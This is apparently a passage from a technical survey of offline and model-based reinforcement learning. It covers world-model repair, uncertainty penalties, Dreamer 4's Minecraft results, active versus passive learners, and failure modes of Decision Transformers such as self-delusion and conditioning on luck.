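*RENEW* describes a way to repair the predictor instead of keeping the policy away from its errors. Someone looks at two imagined trajectories and chooses the more realistic one. If $\ell_\theta(\sigma)$ is the log-probability of trajectory $\sigma$ under the model, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

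$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_\theta(\sigma^0)-\ell_\theta(\sigma^1))}}.$$

Training on the answers makes realistic trajectories more probable. The question has to be about realism, because a person who is asked which trajectory solves a maze better might prefer one that passes through a wall.

The method starts more of its imagined trajectories in states where the predictions of an ensemble of networks differ. In mazes of 10 × 10 cells, 1,600 answers about these trajectories raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 88% to 97%, while the same number about trajectories from evenly chosen states raised it to 93%. In Sokoban, 100,000 answers about trajectories from evenly chosen states made the predictor slightly worse, while the targeted answers improved it.

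These answers came from a program that knew the true transitions, whereas people would make mistakes. Comparisons also carry little information, so a predictor trained on them from scratch needed around a million to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. The maze test measured prediction errors, so it doesn't show how much a policy trained in the repaired model would gain.

### What caution costs

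The uncertainty estimate limits how far a policy trained with these penalties can move from the data. If the best behaviour lies far from the data, an effective penalty will keep the policy away from it, whether or not the predictions there are right. Kidambi and colleagues note that their method can mark a region as unknown even though the model is accurate there.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, find that training directly on the recorded data also pulls the policy towards recorded behaviour. This training weights each action by how often it appears in the data, rather than how often the current policy would take it. If a good policy takes a high-reward action ten times as often as the policy that produced the data, that action gets a tenth of the weight it should have. In a small grid world, this kept the learned policy close to the one that produced the data and slowed learning.

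They correct the reward for both problems:

$$\tilde r=\log r+\alpha\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_c(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $p$ is the real environment, $q$ the source of the training transitions and $\pi_c$ the policy that collected them. For imagined data, the $\alpha$ term deducts reward where the model overestimates an outcome's probability. For recorded data, the $\beta$ term gives a bonus for moving away from the recorded policy. Neither ratio is known, so Luo and colleagues train classifiers to estimate both. Far from the data, the classifier that compares real and imagined transitions has no real examples to learn from, so its estimates there may be no more reliable than an ensemble's.

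A cautious policy can still go beyond the behaviour in the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards so that it also had to jump. Under the new rewards, the best recorded episode scored 1,809. MOPO scored 4,017, plain MBPO 2,971, and the best of the model-free methods, which stay closer to the recorded actions, 1,070. The recordings covered a whole training run, so they probably included many movements that were useless for running but helpful for jumping.

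Errors in the uncertainty estimate are harder to deal with. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, in which case their predictions agree and MOReL does not stop the episode. MOPO's predicted spread also comes from a neural network, so, like the predicted average, it can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

The search for a good policy makes this worse, because it favours places where the predicted reward is too high and the penalty too low. In the earlier example of 100 worthless plans, the highest prediction was about 2.5 on average. If we subtract from each prediction a penalty that averages 1 but has its own independent error, typically as large as the prediction error, the highest score is still about 2.5. A real uncertainty estimate should do better, since it is usually at least partly right about which predictions are bad, but the engineer can't tell how much better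 from the fixed dataset alone.

### Diamonds from recorded Minecraft play

A policy can achieve much more when it is trained on data recorded by skilled people. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 on recorded human play of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without interacting with it during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent chooses based on raw images. Dreamer 4 also substantially outperformed VPT, an earlier offline agent from OpenAI, with a hundredth of the data. The result shows that Dreamer 4 can obtain diamonds, but not that it can do so reliably.

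Training has three phases:

1. Train a world model to predict video from past frames and actions.
2. Add a policy that imitates the recorded players, given a task, and a predictor of reward.
3. Freeze the world model and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

There is no uncertainty penalty in the third phase. Instead, Hafner and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the imitating policy and add a cost for moving away from it,

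$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi(a\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(a\mid s)\right],\qquad \beta=0.3.$$

This divergence becomes very large if the policy often takes an action that the imitator almost never would. The policy can therefore choose among actions human players take, but it is penalised heavily for taking others. Every imagined rollout also starts from a recorded situation, as in MBPO.

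Two other choices may limit exploitation. The policy update uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it also means that a greatly exaggerated prediction has no more influence than a slightly optimistic one. They also don't tell the world model which task the agent is pursuing, so that only actions can influence its predictions. Otherwise the model might learn that players who want a diamond tend to find one whatever they do next, a mistake like the one in the bear example.

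The result depended heavily on the recordings. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond, so human play can show every stage of the task, including tools and places that random key presses would almost never lead to. The imitator starts with these skills, and the world model is trained on what happens when someone uses them. Staying near the recorded behaviour is only a small handicap when that behaviour already leads most of the way to the goal.

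The world model could also learn mostly from video without recorded actions. It needed only a small amount of video with actions to learn what the controls do. The policy still needed examples with actions to imitate.

An agent that is allowed to explore can also learn without human recordings. Dreamer 4's predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds from scratch but needed up to 100 million steps of its own play.

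## DreamerV3 on 31 tasks: the same data, with and without one's own experience

An agent that gathers its own data usually does better than one that learns from recorded data, but the two also tend to have different data. Testing whether the gathering itself matters requires two learners with identical data, only one of which chooses it. Richard Held and Alan Hein ran such a test with young animals in 1963. They coupled the movements of a pair so that both animals saw the same things while only one steered. Only the animal that steered learned to see adequately.

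### Two learners, one record

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a version of this experiment with Atari games. Each learner was a neural network that predicted the value of every available action. When playing, it chose the action with the highest predicted value, apart from an occasional random one. The active learner played the game and trained on its own recent experience. The passive learner started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but played only in tests.

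Across 57 games, the passive network generally learned poorly from data that were good enough for its twin. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than three-quarters of the recorded situations, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

Such a record can contain very little about the actions the active learner doesn't favour. Suppose the learner plays at random 1% of the time in a game with 18 actions. In a situation it meets 10,000 times, the record will have thousands of examples of its favourite action but only about six of each of the other 17. If the passive network overrates even one of those 17 enough to rank it above the favourite, it will choose that action.

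Ostrovski and colleagues tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, training a value estimate partly on other value estimates, which lets errors compound. When they gave the passive network the active network's training targets, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive learner still failed in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem but is not its root cause.

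The range of the data mattered more. When the active learner played more random moves, the passive learner's performance came closer to the active learner's. In a harsher test, the researchers copied a trained player, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's continuing play. The copy started out playing well and its data came from the same policy it started with, yet in most games its performance quickly collapsed.

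The copy's performance collapsed even when it only had to predict the total reward that the frozen player went on to collect, which is ordinary regression with no bootstrapping. Its error on recorded actions fell as expected, but its estimates for rarely recorded actions were wrong, and it acted on those estimates.

The third possible cause was the network's tendency to generalise from common actions to rare ones. On small control tasks, passive learning hurt performance less when the network was wider and more when it was deeper. A passive learner that used the active learner's layers for all but the last, and trained only that last layer, played about as well as the active learner. The problem seems to come from training a flexible network on data that rarely include the alternative actions.

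The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive learner's training data came from its own play, and it vanished at 50%.

### Three agents in a maze

These learners predicted values, which depend on the policy. A world model might travel better between agents, because the effect of an action in a given state is the same whoever takes it. Chen and colleagues tested this with DreamerV3, the agent that learned to find Minecraft diamonds from its own play. DreamerV3 stores its experience in a buffer, fits a world model to random samples from the buffer and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. They compared three agents:

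- The active agent works in the usual way and collects its own data.
- The passive agent has the active agent's complete buffer from the start and collects nothing.
- The tandem agent trains its world model on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and also collects nothing.

The passive and tandem agents started from different random weights than the active one. The 31 tasks were 18 with simulated bodies, 8 with a robot arm and 5 simplified Atari games. Some tasks appeared twice, once with camera images and once with numerical readings such as joint angles. Each run covered a million steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds. Chen and colleagues measured each agent's score and its world model's loss on the agent's own test episodes, which is the on-policy error.

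In one task, the agent has to move a ball from the top left of a maze to the bottom right. Only the active agent learned to do it. Chen and colleagues took each agent's final trajectory and counted how often the places along it appeared in the buffer. The median count was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive one and 37 for the tandem one. All three buffers held the same data, so the passive and tandem agents had gone where those data were scarce.

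Both offline agents set off in a poor direction while still in well-recorded parts of the maze, where the world model's loss was low. Once they reached an unfamiliar place, the world model made things worse. At one point, its reconstruction of the scene vaguely showed the ball near the goal when the ball was far away. The policy acts on the world model's internal description of the scene, so a wrong description leads to another bad action and often to another unfamiliar place. The agents sometimes returned to familiar areas by accident, but soon left them again.

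Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction. As with the helicopter, a policy that collects its own data tries whatever the world model overrates, and refitting the model on the results corrects the error. An offline agent gets no new data, so its policy keeps training on the model's overestimates. In the tasks they examined, both offline agents predicted high returns for episodes that earned little.

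A world model is less portable than it looks, because the active agent's data mainly correct the active agent's own mistakes. They help the tandem agent little, even though it trains on all of them. Suppose a maze has 20 dead-end corridors, and each agent's random starting weights make it overrate 4 of them. The active agent visits its 4, which adds their dead ends to the shared data. On average, only 0.8 of the tandem agent's 4 are among those, so 3.2 of its mistakes remain. The chance that the data correct all 4 is 1 in 4,845, and one remaining mistake is enough to mislead a policy that seeks reward.

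Starting the passive agent from the active agent's exact weights didn't help. For the tandem agent, Chen and colleagues mixed a small amount of random variation into those weights. Even a tiny change eventually led to a large difference in score, although they ran this test with only one seed.

### Borrowing the active agent's world model

The offline agents differed from the active one in both their world model and their policy. To separate the effects of the two, Chen and colleagues gave the offline agents the active agent's world model and trained only a policy and its value estimates. One version of the tandem agent received an up-to-date copy of the world model at every training step, while one version of the passive agent used the finished model throughout.

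Even with the borrowed model, the tandem and passive agents often did worse than the active agent. The tandem agent did only slightly worse on a task where a one-legged robot hops, but much worse on one with a four-legged robot. The passive agent's results varied similarly. Chen and colleagues saw signs that borrowing the model helped the tandem agent to varying degrees, but no signs that it helped the passive agent. They suggest that because a frozen model is no longer corrected, the policy can exploit its remaining errors.

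So a badly fitted predictor can't be the only cause. Two policies that train in the same world model can end up with very different scores, and some of the damage happens in training the policy and its value estimates.

The control doesn't rule out the predictor as a cause, though, because the borrowed model is accurate along the active agent's routes and a second policy may take others. Separating the causes completely would require training the second policy in a perfect model, such as the simulator itself. The passive agent also trained without an uncertainty penalty like those in MOPO and MOReL, so its failures reflect plain offline training, not the best offline methods.

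### Collecting data for someone else

If the record showed all 20 corridors of the made-up maze, it would contain the data needed to correct any agent's mistakes. Chen and colleagues tried to produce such records with an exploration method called Plan2Explore. It trains an ensemble of networks to predict what happens next and rewards the agent for reaching places where their predictions disagree, so that the agent collects data where its model is uncertain. MOReL penalizes the same kind of disagreement because its agent can't collect more data and should avoid those places.

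Disagreement avoids the main weakness of the curiosity reward that Ha and Schmidhuber proposed. Even if an outcome is purely random, the networks should agree on its odds after enough examples, so the reward for seeking it fades.

The reward for collecting data was a weighted sum,

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}}\, r_{\text{disag}}, \qquad w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}=1,$$

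where $r_{\text{disag}}$ measures the disagreement. A separate policy, trained only on the task reward, took the tests.

With pure exploration ($w_{\text{expl}}=1$), the passive agents generally did better than the active agent whose data they used, and in some tasks they matched an active agent that had pursued the task from the start. The tandem agents did about as well as the active agent in most tasks. On two hard tasks, running on four legs and picking up and placing an object, every agent did much worse with pure exploration data than with task-oriented data, because the exploration data was broad but too little of it was relevant to the task.

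Mixing the two rewards helped there. The best exploration weight was 0.5 for the four-legged robot and 0.9 for the maze and the pick-and-place task. An engineer therefore has to tune the weight using test runs in the real environment.

### Is expert data enough?

Many robotics datasets contain only skilled demonstrations. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues split the active agent's buffer in the middle and treated the later half, which consists mostly of successful episodes, as expert data. They trained passive agents on each half separately and on a random sample of the same size from the whole buffer. Training on the later half alone lowered the agents' scores and the accuracy of their predictions. Adding early data, which contains less skilled behavior, reduced the problem.

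The maze was an exception. The active agent had solved it before the halfway point, so the later half of its data mainly repeated the same route, and training on the earlier half alone eventually gave better results than training on the mixture. This fits the explanation that the agents lacked variety in their data rather than skill.

Several experiments from 2026 are consistent with this result, though none repeats the three-agent comparison. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained two copies of a world model on the same 200 expert demonstrations. One copy also received 1,000 episodes from an early version of a robot policy, whose behaviour was more varied, and the other received 1,000 from the final version. The copy with the early episodes predicted better at every horizon in both tasks. However, the test episodes came from many versions of the policy, which favours the copy trained on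 more varied data, and the paper compared only the copies' predictions, not the rewards of policies trained in them.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared robot video predictors trained on six hours of human demonstrations with ones trained on six hours of "play", in which a robot attempts varied instructions proposed by another model. The predictors were scored on how different their video looked from the real one, so lower is better. Training on play instead of demonstrations lowered the score from 0.080 to 0.066 for missed grasps, but only from 0.084 to 0.082 for successful ones. The difference may be larger for missed grasps because demonstrations contain few failures.

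Demonstrations can also lack fast movements. A careful push stops a block at its target, but a faster push can send it sliding past. In *Expert-Play Contouring Control*, Cho, Jung and colleagues (2026) therefore took only the intended course of the task from slow expert demonstrations and trained the world model on fast, unskilled play. Averaged over three tasks, their robot got twice as much done in the same time as one that imitated the expert.

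In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) report a result less favourable to Chen and colleagues' advice. They trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks and adapted it to 10 new ones with 50 recorded trajectories per task. They then let a planner use the model and scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Source of the 50 trajectories | Planner's score |
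|---|---|
| None (before adaptation) | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 0.390 |

"Curiosity" here means seeking out places where the world model's warning signals are high. The planner did as well with expert data as with human play, and somewhat better than with curiosity data. With random data, it did worse than with no new data. Each task had only three test episodes, so small differences mean little, but the expert data clearly weren't a handicap.

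Hansen and Wang point out that the planner mostly needs accurate predictions near successful behaviour, which is where expert data lie. Their model was also trained on mixed-quality data from 200 other tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues' agent was trained only on expert trajectories. Combining all the data sources gave the best results, which is close to what Chen and colleagues recommend.

The amount of data also matters. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a world model of Four Rooms, a small grid maze, trained only on expert trajectories. With 150 trajectories, the model ignored the action it received and predicted the expert's usual move, but with 300,000 it responded almost perfectly to every action. Presumably, in a maze that small, 300,000 trajectories contain enough of the expert's rare deviations for the model to learn what other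 actions do. The paper raises the possibility that today's largest video models are still at the low end of this scale.

Dreamer 4, a possible counterexample, obtained its diamonds without any experience of its own, but its training data was presumably much broader than the later half of one agent's buffer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later updates, attributes its success to an expressive world model and 2,500 hours of varied human play.

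### A tenth of one's own experience

The other remedy is to let the passive agent collect some data. Chen and colleagues first used a fixed schedule: the agent ran its current policy for 2,000 steps at regular intervals and added the resulting data to the buffer. Intervals of 4,000, 20,000 and 200,000 steps added 50%, 10% and 1% of the original amount of data.

Ten per cent of their own experience was enough to bring the passive agents back to the active agent's level. This is roughly in line with the 10–20% that helped the Atari players, and much less than the half that Ross and Bagnell's helicopter method takes from the current policy. The amount probably matters less than where the data come from. In the made-up maze, the passive agent has to visit only the 3.2 corridors that still mislead it.

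Adding one per cent of the agent's own data didn't reliably improve the scores. On some hopping-robot, walking-robot and maze tasks, they fluctuated widely and sometimes fell below those of agents with no data of their own. Chen and colleagues suspect that the score rises after each new batch, then falls as the model overfits the old data. The few new episodes, which come from a different policy, may also disrupt the model's fit without correcting it.

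In the simplified Space Invaders, the passive agent solved the task without help and learned faster than the active one. Passive agents also learned faster at first in the four-legged running and pick-and-place tasks, because their buffers contained successful episodes from the start, while the active agents had to become good before they could record any. In pick-and-place, this advantage later disappeared as the world model's loss rose. The tandem agents never had this early advantage because they received the data in its original order.

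### Letting the predictor's loss decide

The tasks differ so much in how much data they need that a fixed schedule wastes effort on some of them. Chen and colleagues therefore tried a rule based on the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\text{world-model loss on the current policy's test episodes}}{\text{world-model loss on episodes in the buffer}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means the policy's own episodes are about as predictable as the recorded ones. Every 5,000 steps, the agent ran four test episodes, and if the ratio exceeded 1.35, it collected 2,000 steps of new data. Its scores were similar to those with the fixed 10% schedule, but the added data averaged only 5.67% of the buffer. Collecting data after every check would have added 40%, so the agent did so after about one check in seven.

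The amount needed varied widely around the average. Half the tasks needed 3.6% or less, and two needed none. A task in which an arm reaches for a target needed 20.3% with camera images but only 2.3% with numerical readings. For a walking humanoid the order was reversed, with 3.6% for images and 17.8% for readings. These amounts would be hard to guess in advance, which is a good argument for an adaptive rule.

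Performance isn't very sensitive to the threshold. In a trial on three tasks, a threshold of 1.65 worked about as well as 1.35 and used less data. Training became less stable at 2.0, and at 1.2 the agent collected about 10% without doing much better.

The 5.67% figure, however, leaves out the test episodes. An episode in the maze lasts 500 steps, so each check takes 2,000 steps in the real environment, as many as the data collection it can trigger. The 200 checks in a full run therefore use about seven times as many steps as the average amount of data added. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule depends on these tests and suggest checking less often. An engineer with a real robot would presumably also keep the test episodes as training data, but the saving in robot time is still smaller than the 5.67% figure suggests.

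As in the earlier examples of objective mismatch, predictor loss can stay low while the agent fails. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one passive agent scored badly although its world model's loss was low. A car that hits the player sends it back to the familiar starting position, so the agent never spends long in unfamiliar states. The adaptive rule collected no data in that game.

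Broad data can also make the loss a poor guide to the score, because a world model that is accurate nearly everywhere has a low loss whether or not the policy has learned the task. After training on pure exploration data, the passive agent did much worse than the active one on the image-based reaching task, which gives a reward only at the target. Chen and colleagues think it found too few useful rewards among so many irrelevant episodes. On the version with numerical readings instead of images, the loss stayed low despite a poor score.

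*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses a similar trigger for robots that are already at work. DreamerV3's world model keeps predicting the next 15 steps, and if its error on observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from the recent average, the robot starts collecting data and retraining. The cause is usually a change in the environment, such as a damaged joint, and not covariate shift. Domberg and Schildbach therefore discard the old data, which describe the robot before the change, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents keep theirs.

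When a physical model car that had learned to drive in simulation was put on a real track, its prediction errors jumped and it crashed. After about eight minutes of retraining it drove stably, and after roughly half an hour it earned as much reward as it had in simulation.

Then they put socks on the rear wheels. The car began to slip in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly changed. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning peaked clearly, but averaging over all the variables hid this.

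## Decision Transformers: when the predictor also predicts the actions

DreamerV3 uses one network to predict what an action will do and another to choose actions. A predictor can choose actions without a second network if it learns which recorded actions tended to come before high rewards. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds such a predictor from a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

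Before training a Decision Transformer, an engineer calculates the return-to-go at every step of each recorded trajectory, meaning the total reward from that step to the end. The network takes returns-to-go, states and actions in order and learns to predict each action from what came before it. To turn the predictor into a policy, the engineer enters a target return, such as an expert's score, as the first return-to-go. The system takes the predicted action, reduces the target by the reward it receives, and repeats. The policy is therefore roughly $p(a\mid s,R)$, the share of recorded cases with state $s$ and return-to-go $R$ in which the action was $a$.

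A Decision Transformer can learn goal-directed behaviour from random data. Chen, Lu and colleagues trained one only on random walks through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step until the goal. When they set the target return to the highest possible value, the model found the shortest paths. On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, their model averaged a score of 74.7, compared with 46.4 for imitating all the data and 63.9 for a leading model-free method of the time.

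Such a model can run into unfamiliar states like any other predictor, but it can also fail when the data cover everything and it predicts them perfectly. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes two such failures. In an auto-suggestive delusion, the model treats its own earlier actions as evidence about something hidden. In predictor-policy incoherence, the model chooses each action as if the recorded policy will choose the later ones.

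### The model's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives the causal analysis of these delusions. In its simplest example, one box holds a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, without information about which box holds the prize, correctly predicts a prize after every choice the expert makes. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty.

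If $\theta$ is the position of the prize, $a$ the chosen box and $o$ what the box contains, the two relevant probabilities are

$$P(o=\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(o=\text{prize}\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(o=\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)=\tfrac12.$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that something other than the expert's knowledge determined the action, so the action is not evidence about $\theta$. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model may learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the fact that it took them. The hidden knowledge plays the same role as in the forest example with the two bears. Here, though, the mistake of treating its own actions as evidence about $\theta$ also affects the model's next actions, and it can grow.

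They show this with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any particular other machine, should fall to a third of their previous value. But an expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best than if it is not. A model that treats its own choice as an expert's therefore multiplies the odds by $6\times\tfrac13=2$, so losing makes it more confident that machine 3 is the best.

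In one run of 20 rounds, such a model played the same wrong machine 19 times and won only five times. In a second run it mostly played another wrong machine, and in a third it found the best one. When Ortega and colleagues stopped the model from treating its own choices as evidence, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the expert's choices were evidence about the machines. Ortega and colleagues instead let the model act during training while an expert shows what they would have done at each point. The original DAgger collects similar answers, but in its setting they matter less as the model gets better at predicting the expert. When the expert knows something the model can't see, the answers remain necessary however good the model is. Fixed recordings can't supply them, and Ortega and colleagues leave open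 the case where only recordings are available. The problem is small if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a language model lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in the training text often know the answer, so the model can then predict later text as if the guess were correct.

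They also tested a remedy that needs no expert during retraining. The test game is a padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code never change and five vary from game to game, but the experts whose games were recorded know all 15. A small transformer trained on those games learned the ten fixed digits but had to guess the other five. Because the experts never needed a second try, the transformer greatly overestimated the chance that its own guesses would open the lock.

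Douglas and colleagues then let the model play, labelled its failures as failures, and trained it on these games. The divergence between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. A model that is certain of an outcome that has a one-in-four chance would score 1.39. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the retraining mainly corrected its predictions. The expert games were still valuable, because a model trained only on random moves succeeded 0.05% of the time.

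### A two-step example

Predictor-policy incoherence can occur without hidden knowledge. Suppose a player can take a safe action, which wins 60% of the time, or a risky one, which wins only if the next action is correct. A win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, so the safe action has an average reward of 0.6. The recorded policy chooses the two actions equally often, and after the risky action it takes the correct next action half the time.

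With unlimited data, a predictor values the safe action at 0.6 and the risky one at 0.5. Both numbers are correct for the recorded policy. A player who relies on them chooses the safe action, although the risky one would earn 1 if followed by competent play.

The model could even provide that follow-up. If the engineer conditions it on winning, it always predicts the correct second action, because nobody in the data won after a wrong one. But it predicts the risky first action with a probability of only

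$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.6}\approx0.45,$$

which is lower than the recorded policy's 0.5. Sampling actions from these predictions wins 78% of the time. Always taking the most probable action wins only 60%, because the player never tries the risky one.

The effect is stronger when success takes more steps. Douglas and colleagues use a card game with three choices in a row, where one sequence guarantees a win. Only a third of the wins in their random data began with the first card of that sequence.

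This failure occurs because the relation between input and outcome depends on which policy acts next. The risky action wins half the time if the recorded policy acts next and every time if a competent policy does. Covariate shift alone does not explain the failure, since the recorded policy takes every action often and the predictor makes no errors on the data. A world model avoids this problem by predicting the result of one action at a time, so a planner can choose better actions afterward.

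The example also depends on the safe action's return being random. If the safe action always returned 0.6, a model with a target return of 1 would choose the risky action, because no safe play in the data would have returned 1. This helps explain why training on random walks was enough to find shortest paths in a graph where every move had a fixed result.

### Retraining on the model's own successes

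Douglas and colleagues propose running the conditioned model, keeping the trajectories that succeed, and training on them. Each round replaces the policy $\pi$ with

$$\mathcal G(\pi)(a\mid s)=p_\pi(a\mid s,\text{win})=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\pi(\text{win}\mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{win}\mid s)}.$$

In the two-step example, the first round lowers the probability of the risky action from 50% to 45%, but also makes every follow-up correct. From then on the risky action always wins, so each round multiplies its odds against the safe one by $1/0.6$, or about 1.67. Its probability rises to 58%, 70% and 79% in the next three rounds and reaches 95% in the seventh.

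They prove that repeating this step leads to an optimal policy in the limit. The theorem covers games with finitely many states, actions and steps, a fixed starting state, and a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. It also requires the first policy to have full support, meaning that it gives every action in every state a probability above zero.

For a single decision, the policy after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,P(\text{win}\mid a)^k,$$

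so the actions most likely to win eventually crowd out the rest. In a longer game, the same argument applies first to the last decision. Once the last decision is nearly optimal, the decision before it has the right follow-up, and so on back to the start.

Full support is necessary because each round of retraining only multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't introduce a correct follow-up that the recorded policy never took. In practice, full support isn't sufficient. The random policy in the ten-step walk has full support, but its recorded episodes may contain no success to train on.

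Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning, let it play 10,000 games against a random opponent, and retrained it on those games in two rounds. Its average score when moving first, with a draw counted as half a win, rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83.

The measured incoherence, which is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without conditioning on a win, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which only guarantees that the divergence disappears in the limit. In the two-step example, the divergence at the first choice also rises from 0.004 to 0.032 after one round before it shrinks. The experiment therefore shows that play improved, but not yet that the model became more coherent. Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future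 work.

### Luck and skill

When outcomes depend on chance, a high return in the data may reflect luck. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) give an example with three actions that the recorded policy chooses equally often. The first always returns 1. The second returns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average return is −2.5, and the third also loses on average. A third of the recorded plays that returned exactly 1 came from the second action. A model with a target return of 1 therefore chooses the second action a third of the time and gets an average return of −0.17, however much data it has.

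Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the example, conditioning changes them, because the gamble always wins in the selected plays. They therefore group trajectories so that the group reveals how the player acted but nothing about luck, and condition on each group's average return. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

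*DT-JEPA* (2026) describes other variants that condition on future states or on example trajectories. Conditioning on a future state doesn't remove the problem by itself, since a player can also reach a state by luck.

Retraining repeatedly on only the successes can remove choices that succeeded by luck. In the gambling example, the losing bet's share falls from a third to a fifth and then a ninth, because it succeeds only half as often as the certain payment. But this maximises the chance of hitting the target, not necessarily the average reward. If the target is a jackpot that only a lottery pays, the policy ends up buying tickets whatever they cost.

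Keeping only successes also discards a lot of data. The Online Decision Transformer, which continues learning in the real environment, avoids this by relabelling. The engineer asks for a high return, lets the model act, and then replaces the requested return with the return the model achieved, so a failed attempt becomes an example of how to get a low return.

Relabelling reintroduces luck, because the examples for a given return now include episodes that aimed for something else and got that return by chance. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that a closely related method need not converge to an optimal policy in a wide class of stochastic environments.

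*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods converge to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments and, under some further conditions, end up close to optimal in nearly deterministic ones. If training uses only episodes that achieved what the engineer asked for, the method becomes reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that converges even when outcomes depend partly on chance. The reward-weighted regression update is the same as Douglas and colleagues' $\mathcal G$. These results assume unlimited data and a finite environment. The paper notes that reward-weighted regression learns more slowly because it uses far fewer episodes.

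### Fine-tuning in the environment

Luo and Zhu (2026) found in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* that relabelling also conflicts with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Many of these algorithms use importance weights, which here are ratios of an action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that took it. Suppose the engineer asked for 100 points, the model took an action it had given a probability of 0.5, and the episode earned 30. After relabelling, the formula uses the probability the model would have given that action if asked for 30, which might be 0.01 instead of 0.5. The ratio is then meaningless, and training becomes unstable.

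Luo and Zhu therefore keep the requested return. Their method tries several short continuations from the same state and makes the actions in the better ones more probable. The table compares average scores over three runs for different ways of fine-tuning the same kind of model. "Mixed" adds a small reinforcement learning term to relabelled imitation.

| Tasks and starting data | No fine-tuning | Relabelled imitation | Mixed | Reinforcement learning only |
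|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 106.7 |
| Locomotion, medium and mixed-quality | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 129.6 |
| Door, hammer and pen | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 109.2 |
| AntMaze | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 96.9 |

Relabelled imitation helped when the starting data contained fairly good behaviour, but gained little from random data. Luo and Zhu cite Yan and colleagues (2024), who argue that imitation teaches the model how its actions should change with the target return, but to improve, the model must know how changing its actions affects the return. A model that has seen only poor returns has little basis for predicting what an excellent run looks like.

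Luo and Zhu's reinforcement learning methods achieved better final scores than the alternatives and needed far fewer training updates, but they required several to tens of times more interaction with the environment. The main version also restarts the simulator from chosen states, which is rarely possible with a real robot. A variant that estimates the value of each action instead of restarting remained competitive in their tests.

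## Predictors of human approval: frozen against updated

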